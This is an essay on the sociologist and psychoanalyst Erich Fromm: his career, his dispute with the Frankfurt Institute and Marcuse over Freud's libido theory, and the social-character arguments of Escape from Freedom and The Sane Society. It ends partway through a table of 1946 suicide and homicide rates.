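# Erich Fromm: his career, his disputes and his criticism of technological society

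## Fromm's career from Heidelberg to Locarno

Erich Fromm (1900–1980) was a German-born sociologist and psychoanalyst who spent most of his working life in the United States and Mexico. He wrote some twenty books, including *Escape from Freedom* (1941), *The Sane Society* (1955) and *The Art of Loving* (1956). In them he argued that society shapes the character of its members, that a whole society can be mentally unhealthy, and that industrial society was turning people into parts of a machine. He came to psychoanalysis from sociology and never qualified as a physician, which mattered a good deal in America. He helped to found several of the institutions where he taught.

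### Frankfurt and Heidelberg

Fromm was the only child of an Orthodox Jewish wine merchant in Frankfurt am Main. A great-uncle, Ludwig Krause, gave him his first lessons in the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and commentary. At sixteen he joined the students around Nehemia Nobel, a Frankfurt rabbi who was a gifted preacher drawn to mysticism. Rainer Funk, Fromm's last assistant and his literary executor, describes this upbringing in *Life And Work Of Erich Fromm* and dates Fromm's interest in mass behaviour to the First World War. Fromm recalled that when the war ended he was "obsessed by the question of how war was possible". In 1919 he had a part in founding the Freies Jüdisches Lehrhaus, a Frankfurt house of Jewish study. *Important Dates*, his estate's chronology on Fromm Online, calls him a co-founder, but the article *Erich Fromm und Das Freie Jüdische Lehrhaus in Frankfurt*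 describes him as a student who took part and later lectured there.

Fromm began university as a law student, spending two semesters in Frankfurt before moving to Heidelberg in 1919. By the following winter he was attending classes on the stock exchange, social movements and the theory of Marxism, and in the summer of 1920 he changed departments to study under the sociologist Alfred Weber, Max Weber's brother. He also visited Salman Baruch Rabinkow, a Talmud teacher with Hasidic sympathies, nearly every day, and they studied Jewish history and sociological questions together.

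Fromm took his doctorate in 1922 with a dissertation published in English as *The Jewish Law* (2022). He asked how the Jews of the diaspora had remained one people after losing their state, their territory and a common spoken language, and without forming a church. His answer was the Law, the rabbinic rules that govern prayer, food, marriage and the working week. The Law united Jews by requiring the same conduct of everyone, as dogma unites a church, but it left belief largely to the individual. One Jew might think of God as a philosopher does and another as a mystic does, as long as both kept the same rules.

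Fromm studied three movements. The Karaites, a sect that arose in Babylonia in the eighth century, rejected the authority of the rabbis and left each believer to interpret scripture for himself. Having loosened the Law, they needed something else to hold them together, so they drew up binding articles of faith, which Judaism had not had before. They still splintered, and Fromm mentions a report that the Karaites of Jerusalem were always one man short of the ten required for congregational prayer. Reform Judaism, which grew up in Western Europe as Jews gained civil rights, abandoned the principle of the Law altogether, and Fromm blamed an upper class that had adapted to capitalist society. Hasidism, a mystical revival among the poor Jews of eighteenth-century Eastern Europe, kept the old Law binding and brought new religious feeling to it.

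The comparison is hardly neutral, since Fromm was still living by strict Orthodox rules when he wrote it and dismissed Reform as an "uncreative ideological loophole" that stood in for mass baptism. In his afterword to the dissertation, Funk finds an outline of Fromm's later social psychology. He is partly right, because Fromm was already explaining what people do by the practice they share. But Fromm took most of his concepts from Alfred Weber, and he did not yet explain how a shared way of life shapes an individual's wishes and fears.

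### Training as a psychoanalyst

Psychoanalysis is both a method of treatment and a theory of mind, developed by the Viennese physician Sigmund Freud. According to the theory, much of what people do comes from wishes and conflicts that they have pushed out of consciousness. In treatment, the patient talks as freely as possible, about dreams among other things, and the analyst tries to uncover these wishes and conflicts.

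Libido theory was Freud's account of where these wishes come from. Libido is sexual energy in a broad sense, present from infancy and centred in turn on the mouth, the anus and the genitals. If a child's development gets stuck at one of these stages, the energy returns in altered form as a lasting character trait. Freud's best-known example is the orderly, stingy and stubborn adult, whose traits he traced to the stage at which a child learns to control its bowels. On this view, character is fundamentally transformed instinct, and society shapes it mainly through what parents permit and forbid.

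Fromm learned psychoanalytic theory from the psychiatrist Frieda Reichmann, with whom he opened a small psychoanalytic sanatorium in Heidelberg in 1924. Future analysts have to undergo analysis themselves, and she conducted his first. They married in 1926, the year he gave up Orthodox Jewish practice. He then underwent further analysis with Wilhelm Wittenberg in Munich, Karl Landauer in Frankfurt and Hanns Sachs in Berlin. In 1929 Fromm joined Landauer, Reichmann and the physician Heinrich Meng in founding a psychoanalytic institute in Frankfurt. In 1930 he completed his training at the Berlin Psychoanalytic Institute and opened a practice in Berlin. He also met Siegfried Bernfeld and Wilhelm Reich there, two analysts who were trying to combine Freud with Marx.

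The encyclopedia entry *Fromm, Erich* (Wells, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) mistakenly says that Fromm completed this training at the Frankfurt Institute for Social Research. He completed it in Berlin, according to the estate's chronology and Funk's entry for the German national biography, *Fromm, Erich Seligmann* (2022). The confusion probably arose because Fromm joined the Institute in the same year.

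That Institute was a centre for social research on broadly Marxist lines, not a training institute for analysts. It was founded in Frankfurt in the 1920s, and its circle later became known as the Frankfurt School. Max Horkheimer, the philosopher who became its director in 1930, wanted a specialist in psychology and put Fromm in charge of that field. The post let Fromm combine Freud's theory of drives and Marx's sociology into one social psychology and try it out in a large survey of German workers and employees. The survey was not published until 1980.

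### Emigration and New York

Tuberculosis interrupted this work in the summer of 1931, and Fromm spent much of the next three years at Davos in the Swiss Alps. In 1933 he gave guest lectures in Chicago at the invitation of Karen Horney, a fellow analyst. The Nazi takeover had meanwhile driven Horkheimer's institute out of Frankfurt, first to Geneva and then, in 1934, to Columbia University in New York. Fromm followed it, emigrating from Switzerland by way of France on 25 May 1934 and reaching New York on 31 May. There he resumed his research, built up a private practice and held a visiting professorship at Columbia from 1935 to 1939. By 1937 he had given up libido theory for a psychology of human relationships, and in 1939 he left the institute after a dispute over this change.

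He now needed another base, which organised psychoanalysis in America would not provide. Thompson (1973), in *History of the White Institute*, recalls that the American Psychoanalytic Association refused to admit non-physicians from Europe. The international association carried them as members at large until it abolished that status in the early 1940s, and Fromm discovered by accident that he was no longer a member.

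Fromm taught at the New School for Social Research in New York from 1941 to 1959, according to Anderson, who writes for the school's own history site. In the spring of 1954 he lectured on mental health in the modern world and asked which features of American culture made for health and which for sickness. *The Sane Society* came out the next year. In 1957 he gave a course on the origin and future of psychoanalysis, and *Sigmund Freud's Mission* followed in 1959. It looks very much as if he used the lectures to develop the books, though nobody seems to have compared the two closely.

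Fromm worked part-time at Bennington College in Vermont through most of the 1940s and was professor of psychology at the University of Michigan from 1945 to 1947. He published *Man for Himself*, his book on ethics and character, in 1947. At the end of the decade he gave the Terry Lectures at Yale, which he published as *Psychoanalysis and Religion* (1950).

The William Alanson White Institute in New York was a more direct response to professional exclusion. Its founders included Fromm, Frieda Fromm-Reichmann, Clara Thompson and the psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan. According to *Our History*, Kwawer's account from within the institute, they objected to rigid clinical practice and to organised medicine's control over training. Their "interpersonal" approach focused on how people, including analyst and patient, influence one another.

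Sources disagree about when the institute began. Sobel's (1980) *New York Times* obituary, *Erich Fromm Dies in Switzerland; Psychoanalyst and Author Was 79*, gives 1943, while Smith's (1980) *Washington Post* obituary, *Psychoanalist and Philosopher Erich Fromm Dies*, gives 1946. Kwawer's timeline accounts for both dates. The founders set up the institute in 1943 as the New York branch of the Washington School of Psychiatry, and it incorporated under its own name in 1946. Crowley and Green (1983) add that many of the first students had studied with Fromm and Thompson when the two taught alongside Horney, with whom Fromm broke in 1943.

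From 1946 to 1950 Fromm chaired both the faculty and the training committee, so he could help decide who might become an analyst and how. In 1950 the institute certified its first clinical psychologist, although the American association still treated psychoanalysis as a medical speciality. Fromm could also teach his own way of working. Earl Witenberg, a later director, told Sobel that Fromm often sat face to face with patients and actively confronted them with what he saw. Fromm never wrote a book about this technique, and colleagues learned of it mostly by word of mouth.

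### Mexico and the American posts

In June 1950 Fromm moved to Mexico City because a physician had recommended a milder climate for his second wife, Henny Gurland, who was ill. She died two years later. In 1951 the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) appointed him professor extraordinary in its medical faculty. He built up a psychoanalytic section there, although he had no medical degree and American analysts had kept him out for that reason.

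Fromm stayed on the faculty until 1965, when he became professor emeritus. He gave his students their own organisations, the Mexican Psychoanalytic Society in 1956 and the Mexican Psychoanalytical Institute, which opened in 1963. Two of his pupils, Aniceto Aramoni and Jorge Silva García, later took his therapeutic method to several European countries. Fromm also helped to create the International Federation of Psychoanalytic Societies, an umbrella body for societies outside the Freudian mainstream. Funk dates its founding to 1961, and Fromm Online dates it to 1962. Between 1957 and 1963 Fromm studied the character of the inhabitants of one Mexican village, and he published the results with Michael Maccoby in 1970.

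All this time he kept returning to the United States to teach. The estate's chronology leaves out two of these appointments, at Michigan State University and New York University, but there is good evidence for the first. The State Board of Agriculture (1958), which then governed Michigan State, recorded Fromm's appointment at its meeting of 13 June 1958. He was to be Professor of Psychology from 1 July 1958 to 30 June 1959, at a salary of $3,000 a year. The same minutes list an associate professor of political science at $7,500 for ten months, so Fromm's post must have been part-time.

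The start and end dates are less certain. Funk's biography and the Jewish Virtual Library's *Erich Fromm* give 1957 to 1961, while Smith gives 1958 to 1962. A one-year term recorded in the minutes does not rule out an earlier appointment. Sobel credits Fromm with founding an institute of psychology there, which neither of Funk's accounts mentions.

The evidence for Fromm's teaching at New York University comes from biographies, encyclopedias and obituaries. Funk gives the fullest account, in which Fromm was an adjunct professor of psychoanalysis from 1948 and an adjunct professor of psychology at the graduate school after 1962. The Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *Fromm, Erich* (2024) puts him there in 1961. Sobel lists the university among his formal faculty appointments without giving a year. He certainly taught there, but the starting date of the later post could be off by a year.

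During his years in Mexico, Fromm published *The Forgotten Language* (1951), which is about dreams and myths, followed by *The Sane Society* (1955) and *The Art of Loving* (1956). *The Art of Loving* made him known far beyond his profession, and Funk estimates that it has sold roughly 25 million copies worldwide. Fromm also published *Marx's Concept of Man* (1961), *Beyond the Chains of Illusion* (1962), *The Heart of Man* (1964) and *You Shall Be as Gods* (1966) in this period.

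Fromm's fame gave him an audience for his political views. In the mid-1950s he joined the American Socialist Party and tried, without success, to give it a new programme. In 1957 he helped to found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, which took its name from *The Sane Society* and campaigned against the nuclear arms race. In a 1960 essay in the journal *Daedalus*, he proposed that the United States disarm gradually without waiting for an agreement, in the expectation that the Soviet Union would reciprocate. He then published a book on American foreign policy, *May Man Prevail?* (1961), and, according to Fromm Online, took part in a peace conference in Moscow in 1962. From 1965 he spoke widely against the war in Vietnam. A heart attack in December 1966 forced him to slow down and ended his active duties in Mexico, though he still campaigned for Eugene McCarthy in 1968.

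### Locarno

Fromm had begun to spend part of each year in Ticino, the Italian-speaking canton of southern Switzerland, and in 1969 he rented an apartment in Locarno. Sources disagree about when he left Mexico for good. *Erich Fromm*, a page from IPU Berlin, the university that houses a Fromm study centre, gives 1973, while Sobel and Anderson give 1974. Funk gives 1973 in the national biography and 1974 in the longer biography. Most likely, Fromm was already living in Switzerland all year round in 1973 and decided to give up his house in Cuernavaca, south of Mexico City, only in 1974, the year Fromm Online gives for that decision.

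With no regular teaching left, Fromm spent his time writing. He had published *The Revolution of Hope* in 1968, and he followed it with *The Anatomy of Human Destructiveness* in 1973 and *To Have or to Be?* in 1976. He died of a heart attack in Muralto, beside Locarno, on 18 March 1980, five days before his eightieth birthday. He was reportedly working on a treatise about psychotherapy at the time.

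## The dispute with Freud's followers and the Frankfurt Institute over character

At Horkheimer's institute, Fromm tried to explain how an economic order shapes what people want. Marx had described the classes of capitalist society but said little about why workers put up with exploitation, or why a rich owner goes on accumulating. Force and calculated self-interest explain only part of this. Fromm tried to explain the rest with a theory of character. He first based it on Freud's theory of libido, but in 1937 he began to base it on people's relations to one another. The change helped end his career at the institute, and his former colleagues were still attacking it in the 1950s.

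### The theory of 1932

Fromm published the theory in *The Method and Function of an Analytic Social Psychology* (1932), which appeared in the first volume of the institute's journal. The theory starts from how people make their living. Fromm accepted Freud's view that the drives are a biological given, but he thought that they could change a great deal and that economic conditions were mainly what changed them.

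Fromm called the family the "psychological agency" of society because the economy affects a small child through its parents, who feel, behave and bring up children in the manner of their class. Freud thought family conflicts were much the same everywhere, above all the Oedipus complex, in which a child desires one parent and sees the other as a rival. Fromm thought these conflicts varied with the society around the family. He wrote in 1936 that the father is the first authority a child meets but only imitates the authority that exists outside the home.

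Weak people can seldom change their surroundings, so they adapt their drives instead, repressing some wishes and redirecting others into forms that their society can use. The wish for admiration, for instance, makes people accumulate property where property brings esteem. Fromm expected the same wish to make them serve the community in a society that honoured service.

People who have adapted to the same conditions end up with similar strivings. Fromm called the common pattern the libidinal structure of society and compared it to cement, because it makes people want to do what the economy requires of them. Adult character changes slowly, however, and may no longer fit the economy after the economy has changed. Libidinal energies may then stop holding society together and, in Fromm's phrase, "turn into dynamite". He later renamed the pattern social character, the core of traits that members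 of a group share because they share a way of life. In a passage that the International Erich Fromm Society (2024) quotes, he describes differences between individuals as mostly variations on that core.

The philosopher Axel Honneth dismissed Fromm's early theory as crude functionalism, which explains whatever exists in a society by its usefulness to that society. Morain (2025), in *Analytic Social Psychology as Critical Social Theory*, rejects the charge. On Morain's reading, Fromm regarded a smoothly working society as an achievement that could break down at several points: between society and family, between family and child, or within the child's own mind. The remark about dynamite supports this reading. Still, Fromm listed only where the mechanism might fail and left the question of when it would to later research.

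The type Fromm developed most fully was the authoritarian character, which seeks to submit to those above and dominate those below. He described it in his contribution to the institute's *Studies on Authority and the Family* (1936). A child takes in the father's commands as a superego, Freud's term for the part of the mind that judges and forbids. The child later sees the qualities of this superego in employers, officials and leaders, and their power strengthens it. Love matters as much as fear in this process because the child wants the father's affection. Fromm also used the theory to distinguish rebellion from revolution. Rebels defy one authority but still need authority, whereas a revolution in the psychological sense replaces that need with independence.

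### The survey of German workers

Fromm tried out this approach in the institute's survey of German workers and employees, which began around 1930. He explained its method in a letter of 14 May 1971 to Martin Jay, a historian of the Frankfurt School, which Kessler and Funk (1992) printed in *Erich Fromm und die Frankfurter Schule*. The researchers recorded each answer word for word. They then read it as an analyst listens to a patient, looking in particular words and turns of phrase for meanings the respondent had not intended. For example, a man might say he believed in equality but write about his wife and children as a sergeant would about recruits.

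The main finding was that respondents' political opinions often did not match their character. Most respondents supported the Social Democrats or the Communists, but only a minority of these supporters gave consistently anti-authoritarian answers, and some clearly leaned towards the authoritarian character. The left-wing parties therefore had fewer dependable opponents of dictatorship than their share of the vote suggested.

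Fromm told Jay that the institute had sent out 3,000 questionnaires, that 700 came back, and that his team analysed all of them. Wolfgang Bonß, who edited the study for its publication in 1980, puts the figures at about 3,300 sent, 1,100 returned and 584 analysed. The difference matters because Friedrich Pollock, the institute's administrator, blamed the delay in publication on questionnaires lost in the flight from Germany, while Fromm insisted that none had gone missing. Bonß's figures fit Pollock's account better than Fromm's. On either count, most of the people approached never replied, and those who did may not have been typical.

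The survey is good evidence that political opinions are a poor guide to character, if one trusts the interpreters, who could easily find the undertones they expected. It provides little evidence about the origin of character, because the researchers questioned adults only once and had no record of their childhoods. A follower of Freud could trace the authoritarian answers to libido, while a critic could trace them to working life.

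### The revision of 1937

By the time the institute had settled in New York, Fromm doubted the libido theory. In December 1936 he wrote to his colleague Karl August Wittfogel that the drives behind social activity were products of social processes, not transformed sexual instincts. Funk quotes the letter in *Erich Fromm's Contribution to Critical Theory*. That winter Fromm made this argument in an 85-page essay with the same title as the 1932 essay.

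Fromm's main example was the "anal" character. He agreed with Freud that thrift, orderliness and stubbornness tend to occur together, but he no longer traced them to a bodily zone and a child's early struggles over its bowels. He thought a "way of life constellation" united the traits. For example, in a family of small shopkeepers who get by because they keep what they have and waste nothing, the children learn to be careful with money and wary of strangers. Their parents may well be strict about toilet training too, but this strictness reflects the family's attitude rather than causing it.

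Accounts differ on what changed Fromm's mind. Funk gives most weight to Fromm's conversations with Harry Stack Sullivan, whose psychotic patients had lost touch with reality, other people and themselves. This suggested that the basic human problem was relatedness rather than sexual satisfaction. Funk also mentions the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Ruth Benedict, and Johann Jakob Bachofen's work on mother-centred societies. Fromm told Jay that the change came almost entirely from his own clinical observation, and that he had read Bachofen years before he trained as an analyst.

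In the same letter he played down the size of the change. He had kept Freud's concepts of the unconscious and of resistance, the patient's unwillingness to let repressed matter come to light. He had also kept the idea of character as a system that channels human energy. He had dropped Freud's metapsychology, the general theory of the energies and instincts behind these observations. Morain agrees that one can translate Fromm's early libido language into the language of relationships with little loss. That seems right for the description of character, but Fromm's colleagues were worried about whether the new theory left any basis for criticising society.

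### The break with the institute

Horkheimer, Marcuse and Leo Löwenthal, the journal's editor and a friend from Fromm's youth, refused to publish the new essay. According to Funk, they believed only the libido theory could support a materialist social science. Libido belongs to the body, whereas "relatedness" sounded to them like a return to idealism. Morain adds that members of the institute also had a political motive, because they thought it wrong to attack Freud while he too was under threat.

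The refusal cooled Horkheimer's friendship with Fromm just as the philosopher Theodor W. Adorno, who disliked Fromm, was moving closer to the institute. In June 1937 Horkheimer wrote to Adorno that the institute absolutely needed him to advance its theory. Fromm remembered that Horkheimer had not objected to his criticism of Freud in Frankfurt or Geneva, and had started defending orthodox Freudianism only after some years in New York. Fromm suspected that Adorno had influenced Horkheimer.

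The final break came in 1939, when the institute was short of money and forced Fromm out despite his lifetime contract. By then he and Horkheimer were also quarrelling about the workers' study. Fromm told Jay that he left partly because Horkheimer was unwilling to publish it, and denied that it remained unpublished because he had left. Horkheimer called the institute's empirical work largely experimental, but Fromm never accepted this description. Funk also holds Horkheimer responsible. But this is Fromm's side of the story, and if nearly half of the returned questionnaires were missing, Horkheimer had a good reason to hesitate. The rejected essay was published even later than the survey, in 1992, two years after Funk found it among Fromm's papers in the New York Public Library.

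### The exchange with Marcuse

In 1946 Adorno attacked Karen Horney's revision of Freud, but on Funk's reading his real target was Fromm, whom he regarded as a conformist. Marcuse made the fullest case in *The Social Implications of Freudian "Revisionism"*, an article published in the socialist magazine *Dissent* in the summer of 1955. He later used it, with some changes, as the *Epilogue* to his book *Eros and Civilization*.

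Marcuse agreed that society shapes people deeply, and he admired Fromm's early essays for showing how. But if society shapes people completely, nothing in them can object to it. In Freud's theory, civilisation has to restrain the sexual drive, and however well people adapt, part of them goes on wanting what society denies them. A critic can use this unmet desire to judge what people lose by adapting. Without it, Marcuse argued, words such as "health" and "maturity" can only mean what the existing society takes them to mean, and psychology ends up teaching people to adjust.

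Marcuse also criticised Fromm's aim in therapy, the full development of a patient's individuality. If individuality means what a person can achieve in society as it is, he argued, then for most people realising it amounts to successful adjustment. If it means more, a cured patient can live only as a rebel or a martyr. Marcuse accused Fromm of wavering between these meanings, and of recommending love and responsibility as though people could practise them and stay sane in a society that Fromm himself called alienated. Fromm used the word for a society in which people face their own powers and products as foreign things that rule them.

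Fromm and Marcuse differed in the same way over the Oedipus complex. Fromm saw the child's attachment to its mother chiefly as a wish to stay protected and put off independence. On this view, the child has to outgrow the attachment, and education can help. Marcuse emphasized the sexual craving, which he saw as a lasting protest against a freedom that requires pain and renunciation.

Marcuse also accused Fromm of moralising. He argued that if the conflict no longer lies in the drives, an unhappy person seems to have failed morally, and social questions become questions about the soul. He could quote Fromm's statement that neurosis is "in the last analysis, a symptom of moral failure".

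Fromm replied in the next issue with *The Human Implications of Instinctivistic "Radicalism"*. He protested that Marcuse had lumped him with Horney and Sullivan, and had quoted them whenever Fromm's own books offered nothing suitable. The complaint had some merit, but Romanetto, in *What lies beyond psychoanalysis*, observes that Fromm had until then said little in print to set himself apart from them.

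He then turned the charge of conformism around. Freud had blamed unhappiness on civilisation as such, so changing society could do little to relieve it. He criticised his own society only for its strict sexual morality, and any liberal reformer could have agreed with him. Sexual freedom did not threaten capitalism either. Fromm wrote that an economy that depends on mass consumption needs people who satisfy every wish at once, and he cited the contented, promiscuous citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. He added that the Nazis had been sexually permissive, which is far too sweeping, since the regime sent homosexual men to concentration camps. His argument about consumption is much stronger. Marcuse himself later argued something similar in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). According to Jansen's *The Frankfurt School's Interest in Freud* (2009), he counted certain ways of gratifying needs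 among the new techniques of control.

Fromm also replaced the sexual drive with a set of needs, including the need to relate to others and the need for a sense of identity. He derived them from the situation of human beings, who belong to nature but are aware of themselves. In his view, a society can frustrate these needs even while it satisfies every instinct, and people then become unhappy or ill. This answers Marcuse's objection in principle, because society does not create the needs. But it does not show that people have them, and Fromm had to defend that claim at length in *The Sane Society*.

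In reply to Marcuse's point about the rebel and the martyr, Fromm agreed that love and integrity are rare in an alienated society but denied that they are impossible. He thought Marcuse was undialectical in overlooking the elements of such a society that already contradict it. He called Marcuse's attitude nihilism, and wrote that if Marcuse were right, a radical thinker would be as much an automaton as everyone else, except that he would know it.

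Marcuse complained in *A Reply to Erich Fromm* (1956) that Fromm had refuted theses Marcuse had never stated, such as that happiness consists in free sexual access to women. Fromm closed the exchange with a short rejoinder. Romanetto discovered that the draft of Marcuse's reply that Fromm received contains a passage missing from the printed version. In it Marcuse accepted the word "nihilism" and defended it as a possibly humanist refusal to go along with inhuman conditions. Romanetto suspects that the editor, Irving Howe, cut the passage to avoid insulting Fromm, who supported the magazine.

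Marcuse was right that Fromm's prose could sound like a sermon and that Fromm needed a standard that did not come from society. But he did not show that only the sexual drive could supply that standard. By Marcuse's own account, Freud held the drive theory and still concluded that therapy could do little more than turn hysterical misery into everyday unhappiness, so a belief in repressed drives can lead to resignation as easily as to revolt.

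In his letter to Jay, Fromm again addressed the charge of moralising. He wrote that people's capacity for freedom and love depends almost entirely on social and economic conditions, and that he had never believed goodwill and preaching could transform society. This position fits *Escape from Freedom*, his account of why people flee from liberty, and *The Sane Society*. It fits *Man for Himself* less well, because that book makes a great deal depend on a person's courage to be himself.

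Fromm and Marcuse ended up closer in their views than the exchange suggests. In notes for one of his last lectures, which Romanetto quotes, Marcuse defined radical change as a change in the predominant character structure. In a draft lecture of 1974, quoted by Jansen, he said that the media, peer groups and economic pressure had largely replaced the family in forming the individual. This weakens Freud's emphasis on early childhood, but it also reduces the family's role in Fromm's theory.

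### The Mexican village

Fromm had meanwhile returned to fieldwork. In an essay on character, Fromm (1942) had predicted that propaganda for ceaseless effort and success would "fall completely flat" among Mexican peasants, because nothing in their character would make them receptive to it. Moving to Mexico gave him a chance to look more closely. In *Social Character in a Mexican Village* (1970), he and Michael Maccoby used the interpretive method of the German survey, and this time they could compare the answers with what they knew of the villagers' work and families.

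Fromm and Maccoby studied about 400 adults, nearly all those in a village of some 800 people, and distinguished three main character types. Receptive people, the most common type, expect good things to come to them from others. This type was especially common among landless labourers, whose families had depended on the old estates. Peasants with their own land were more often hoarding, meaning thrifty and reserved. A small exploitative group included the village's entrepreneurs, who were quick to profit from new opportunities. Receptive men were more likely to drink heavily.

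The hoarding peasants matter most to the dispute with Freud, because the hoarding character is Freud's anal character under another name. If thrift and order come from a way of life, the hoarding character should be common among smallholders, as the study found. But this correlation does not establish the cause. Thrifty people may have been better at keeping their land, and a Freudian could reply that smallholders train their children more strictly. The study also does not answer Marcuse's objection, since he had never denied that economic position and character go together.

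### Fromm's place in the histories

Jay's *The Dialectical Imagination* (1973) was the first large history of the Frankfurt School, and Fromm read two of its chapters in manuscript. In his letter he noted that Jay had spoken to Horkheimer, Pollock, Löwenthal and Marcuse, who more or less agreed with one another, while he alone had opposed them since 1938. He rejected the statement that he had abandoned Freud for Marx, saying that combining the two had been the main aim of his work. He also called the institute's work "to a large extent a fiasco" and considered the volume on authority and the family its one real achievement as a group.

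Funk says that Jay ignored the corrections. Morain thinks that Jay treated Fromm fairly but sympathised with Horkheimer and Adorno. Horkheimer told an interviewer in 1969 that Fromm had been only loosely connected with the institute, although Fromm had spent eight years on its permanent staff. Rickert, in *The Fromm-Marcuse debate revisited*, blames the later neglect of Fromm partly on his former colleagues, especially Marcuse. McLaughlin (2017) reports general agreement that the exchange in *Dissent* did much to damage Fromm's reputation. Yet Marcuse told Jürgen Habermas, a younger philosopher of the Frankfurt School, that the institute had taken up Fromm's early work as part of a radical Marxist social psychology.

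*The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), an American study by Adorno and his co-authors, gave very little credit to Fromm's German survey of the same character type. Fromm conceded that they were perhaps right, because their methods had hardly anything to do with psychoanalysis.

Historians such as Rolf Wiggershaus have since restored some of Fromm's standing. Morain ranks his early essays with the best work of the school but also finds large gaps in them. Fromm had no theory of how groups behave, paid little attention to race, and in his early analyses of Nazism wrote far more about class and the family than about antisemitism.

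## Escape from Freedom and The Sane Society: can a whole society be unwell?

In his reply to Marcuse, Fromm relied on the idea that humans have needs that society does not create. He had been working towards this idea since *Escape from Freedom* (1941), in which he tried to explain why people who have become free give up their freedom. By 1955 he was using these needs to judge whole societies, including peaceful and prosperous ones.

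### The flight from freedom

Fromm began with the Middle Ages. A medieval craftsman had little freedom, but he knew where he belonged. His guild regulated his work, he seldom left his home town, and the Church told him how to be saved. From the Renaissance on, trade and capital broke up this order. People gained "freedom from", the absence of outside constraint, but they did not automatically gain "freedom to", the ability to direct their own lives through work and love. Someone with only the first is independent but alone, and Fromm thought few people could bear that for long.

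*Escape from Freedom*, published in Britain as *The Fear of Freedom*, describes three ways people escape from freedom. Some develop the authoritarian character Fromm had described in 1936. Others become destructive and try to get rid of whatever makes them feel powerless. Conformists take on the thoughts and feelings others expect of them and experience these as their own. Fromm considered conformity the usual escape in modern democracies.

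He applied this first to the Reformation, which he thought appealed to townspeople who had lost the protection of the old order and now had to compete with richer merchants. Luther freed believers from the authority of the Church but told them they were powerless before God and had to submit completely. Calvin taught that God had already decided who would be saved. Fromm saw Calvinists' hard work as a way of coping with the resulting doubt, since success might be a sign of God's favour. His reading of the doctrines is coherent, but he largely had to infer what ordinary believers felt from what their preachers taught.

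The lower middle class had a similar role in his explanation of Nazism. Shopkeepers, artisans and clerks had seen the monarchy fall in 1918 and inflation wipe out their savings in 1923. According to Fromm, they longed for authority and despised the weak, and Hitler gave them a leader to obey and minorities to look down on. Fromm thought most workers were different, but he cited the authoritarian leanings he had found in his German survey as one reason many of them gave in when the crisis came. New Politics, an American socialist journal, still values his account because it treats economic and psychological causes together.

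Later research on the elections supports Fromm only in part. In *Who Voted for Hitler?* (1982), the sociologist Richard Hamilton found that in many large cities the Nazis did best in the wealthiest districts, not in lower-middle-class ones. Jürgen Falter's *Hitlers Wähler* (1991) estimates that about two in five Nazi voters were working-class. The self-employed were over-represented, but religion divided voters more sharply than class did. Protestants were roughly twice as likely as Catholics to vote Nazi. Catholics had a party of their own, and many of their clergy warned them against the Nazis, which explains the gap more simply than Fromm's view of Luther does.

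The best evidence for Fromm's argument comes from Gary King and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*. They found the strongest swing to the Nazis among people whom the Depression had hurt but not put out of work, including shopkeepers, artisans and small farmers. The unemployed were more likely to turn to the Communists. But a shopkeeper in debt had economic reasons to want a change of government, whatever his character, and election results cannot separate the effect of character from that of economic interest.

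### People as goods for sale

*Man for Himself* (1947) continued the argument with a set of character types. Besides the receptive, exploitative and hoarding types that Fromm later looked for in Mexico, it described a modern one, the marketing orientation. People of this type experience themselves as goods to be sold. Suppose two equally competent people apply for an office job. Each must also seem cheerful, reliable and ambitious, and learns from the employer's reaction which personality is in demand. The one who is rejected loses the salary and is also judged to be worth little as a person. Fromm later complained that American schools produced the same character, and quoted report cards that praised pupils for being "desirably independent".

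He contrasted all these types with the productive orientation, in which people use their own powers of reason, love and work. *The Art of Loving* (1956) applies this idea to love, which Fromm regarded as a skill people have to practise, not a feeling that overcomes them when the right person appears. He argued that love consists of care, responsibility, respect and knowledge, and that someone who truly loves one person also loves humanity.

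### A standard of health for whole societies

Freud had already considered whether a whole civilisation could be neurotic, but he noted that a doctor recognises a neurotic patient by the contrast with the normal people around them. If everyone has the same neurosis, there is no such contrast, and the standard has to come from somewhere else. In *The Sane Society*, Fromm (1955) quoted Freud on this problem and tried to supply the standard.

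Fromm called his position normative humanism, the view that human nature supplies a standard of mental health by which societies can be judged. Human beings have lost most of the instinct that largely guides other animals, but they have gained reason and self-awareness, so they know that they are separate from others and will die. Every culture has to help its members live with this knowledge, and he thought some ways of doing so were objectively better than others.

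He derived five needs from this situation:

- **Relatedness.** People have to form ties with others. They can do so through love, or by submitting and dominating.
- **Transcendence.** People want to be more than passive creatures. They can create things or, failing that, destroy them.
- **Rootedness.** People need to feel at home in the world. They can find a home in fellowship with all human beings, or cling to mother, clan and soil.
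- **Identity.** People need a sense of who they are. They can get it from their own powers or from belonging to a crowd.
- **A frame of orientation and devotion.** People need a picture of the world and something to devote themselves to. The picture can be rational or irrational, but nobody can stay sane without one.

According to Fromm, a person becomes insane if one of these needs is not met at all, and develops a neurosis or a milder defect if it is met poorly. When most people in a society share the defect, nobody notices it, and Fromm called this the pathology of normalcy. His example was the early Calvinist who felt worthless and feared damnation. Such a person might have broken down in another society, but other Calvinists regarded the anxiety as piety.

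Fromm thought that modern societies also supplied entertainment and news that acted like drugs against the societies' own defects. He predicted that if films, radio, television, newspapers and sports events stopped for four weeks, thousands of people would have nervous breakdowns. He asked several classes of students to imagine three days alone in a room with good books but no radio or light reading. About 90 per cent of each class expected reactions ranging from panic to a very trying time. But the students were only guessing how they would feel, and even a real experiment might have shown only that people dislike losing their habits.

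### The figures on suicide, homicide and alcoholism

Fromm opened the book with statistics, although he found no adequate ones on mental illness itself. As he pointed out, hospital admissions depend on how many beds a country provides. He mentioned that mental illness accounted for 17.7 per cent of rejections of American draftees in the Second World War, but this is a share of the men rejected, not of the men examined. For an international comparison he used World Health Organization figures on suicide and homicide in 1946. They covered sixteen countries, with the parts of the United Kingdom counted separately. These are the rates per 100,000 adults in eleven of them:

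| Country | Suicide | Homicide | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 35.09 | 0.67 | 35.76 |
| Switzerland | 33.72 | 1.42 | 35.14 |
| Finland | 23.35 | 6.45 | 29.80 |
| United States | 15.52 | 8.50 | 24.02 |
| Sweden | 19.74 | 1.01 | 20.75 |
| Portugal | 14.24 | 2.79 | 17.03 |
| Italy | 7.67 | 7.38 | 15.05 |
| Spain | 7.71 | 2.88 | 10.59 |
| Scotland | 8.06 | 0.52 | 8.58 |
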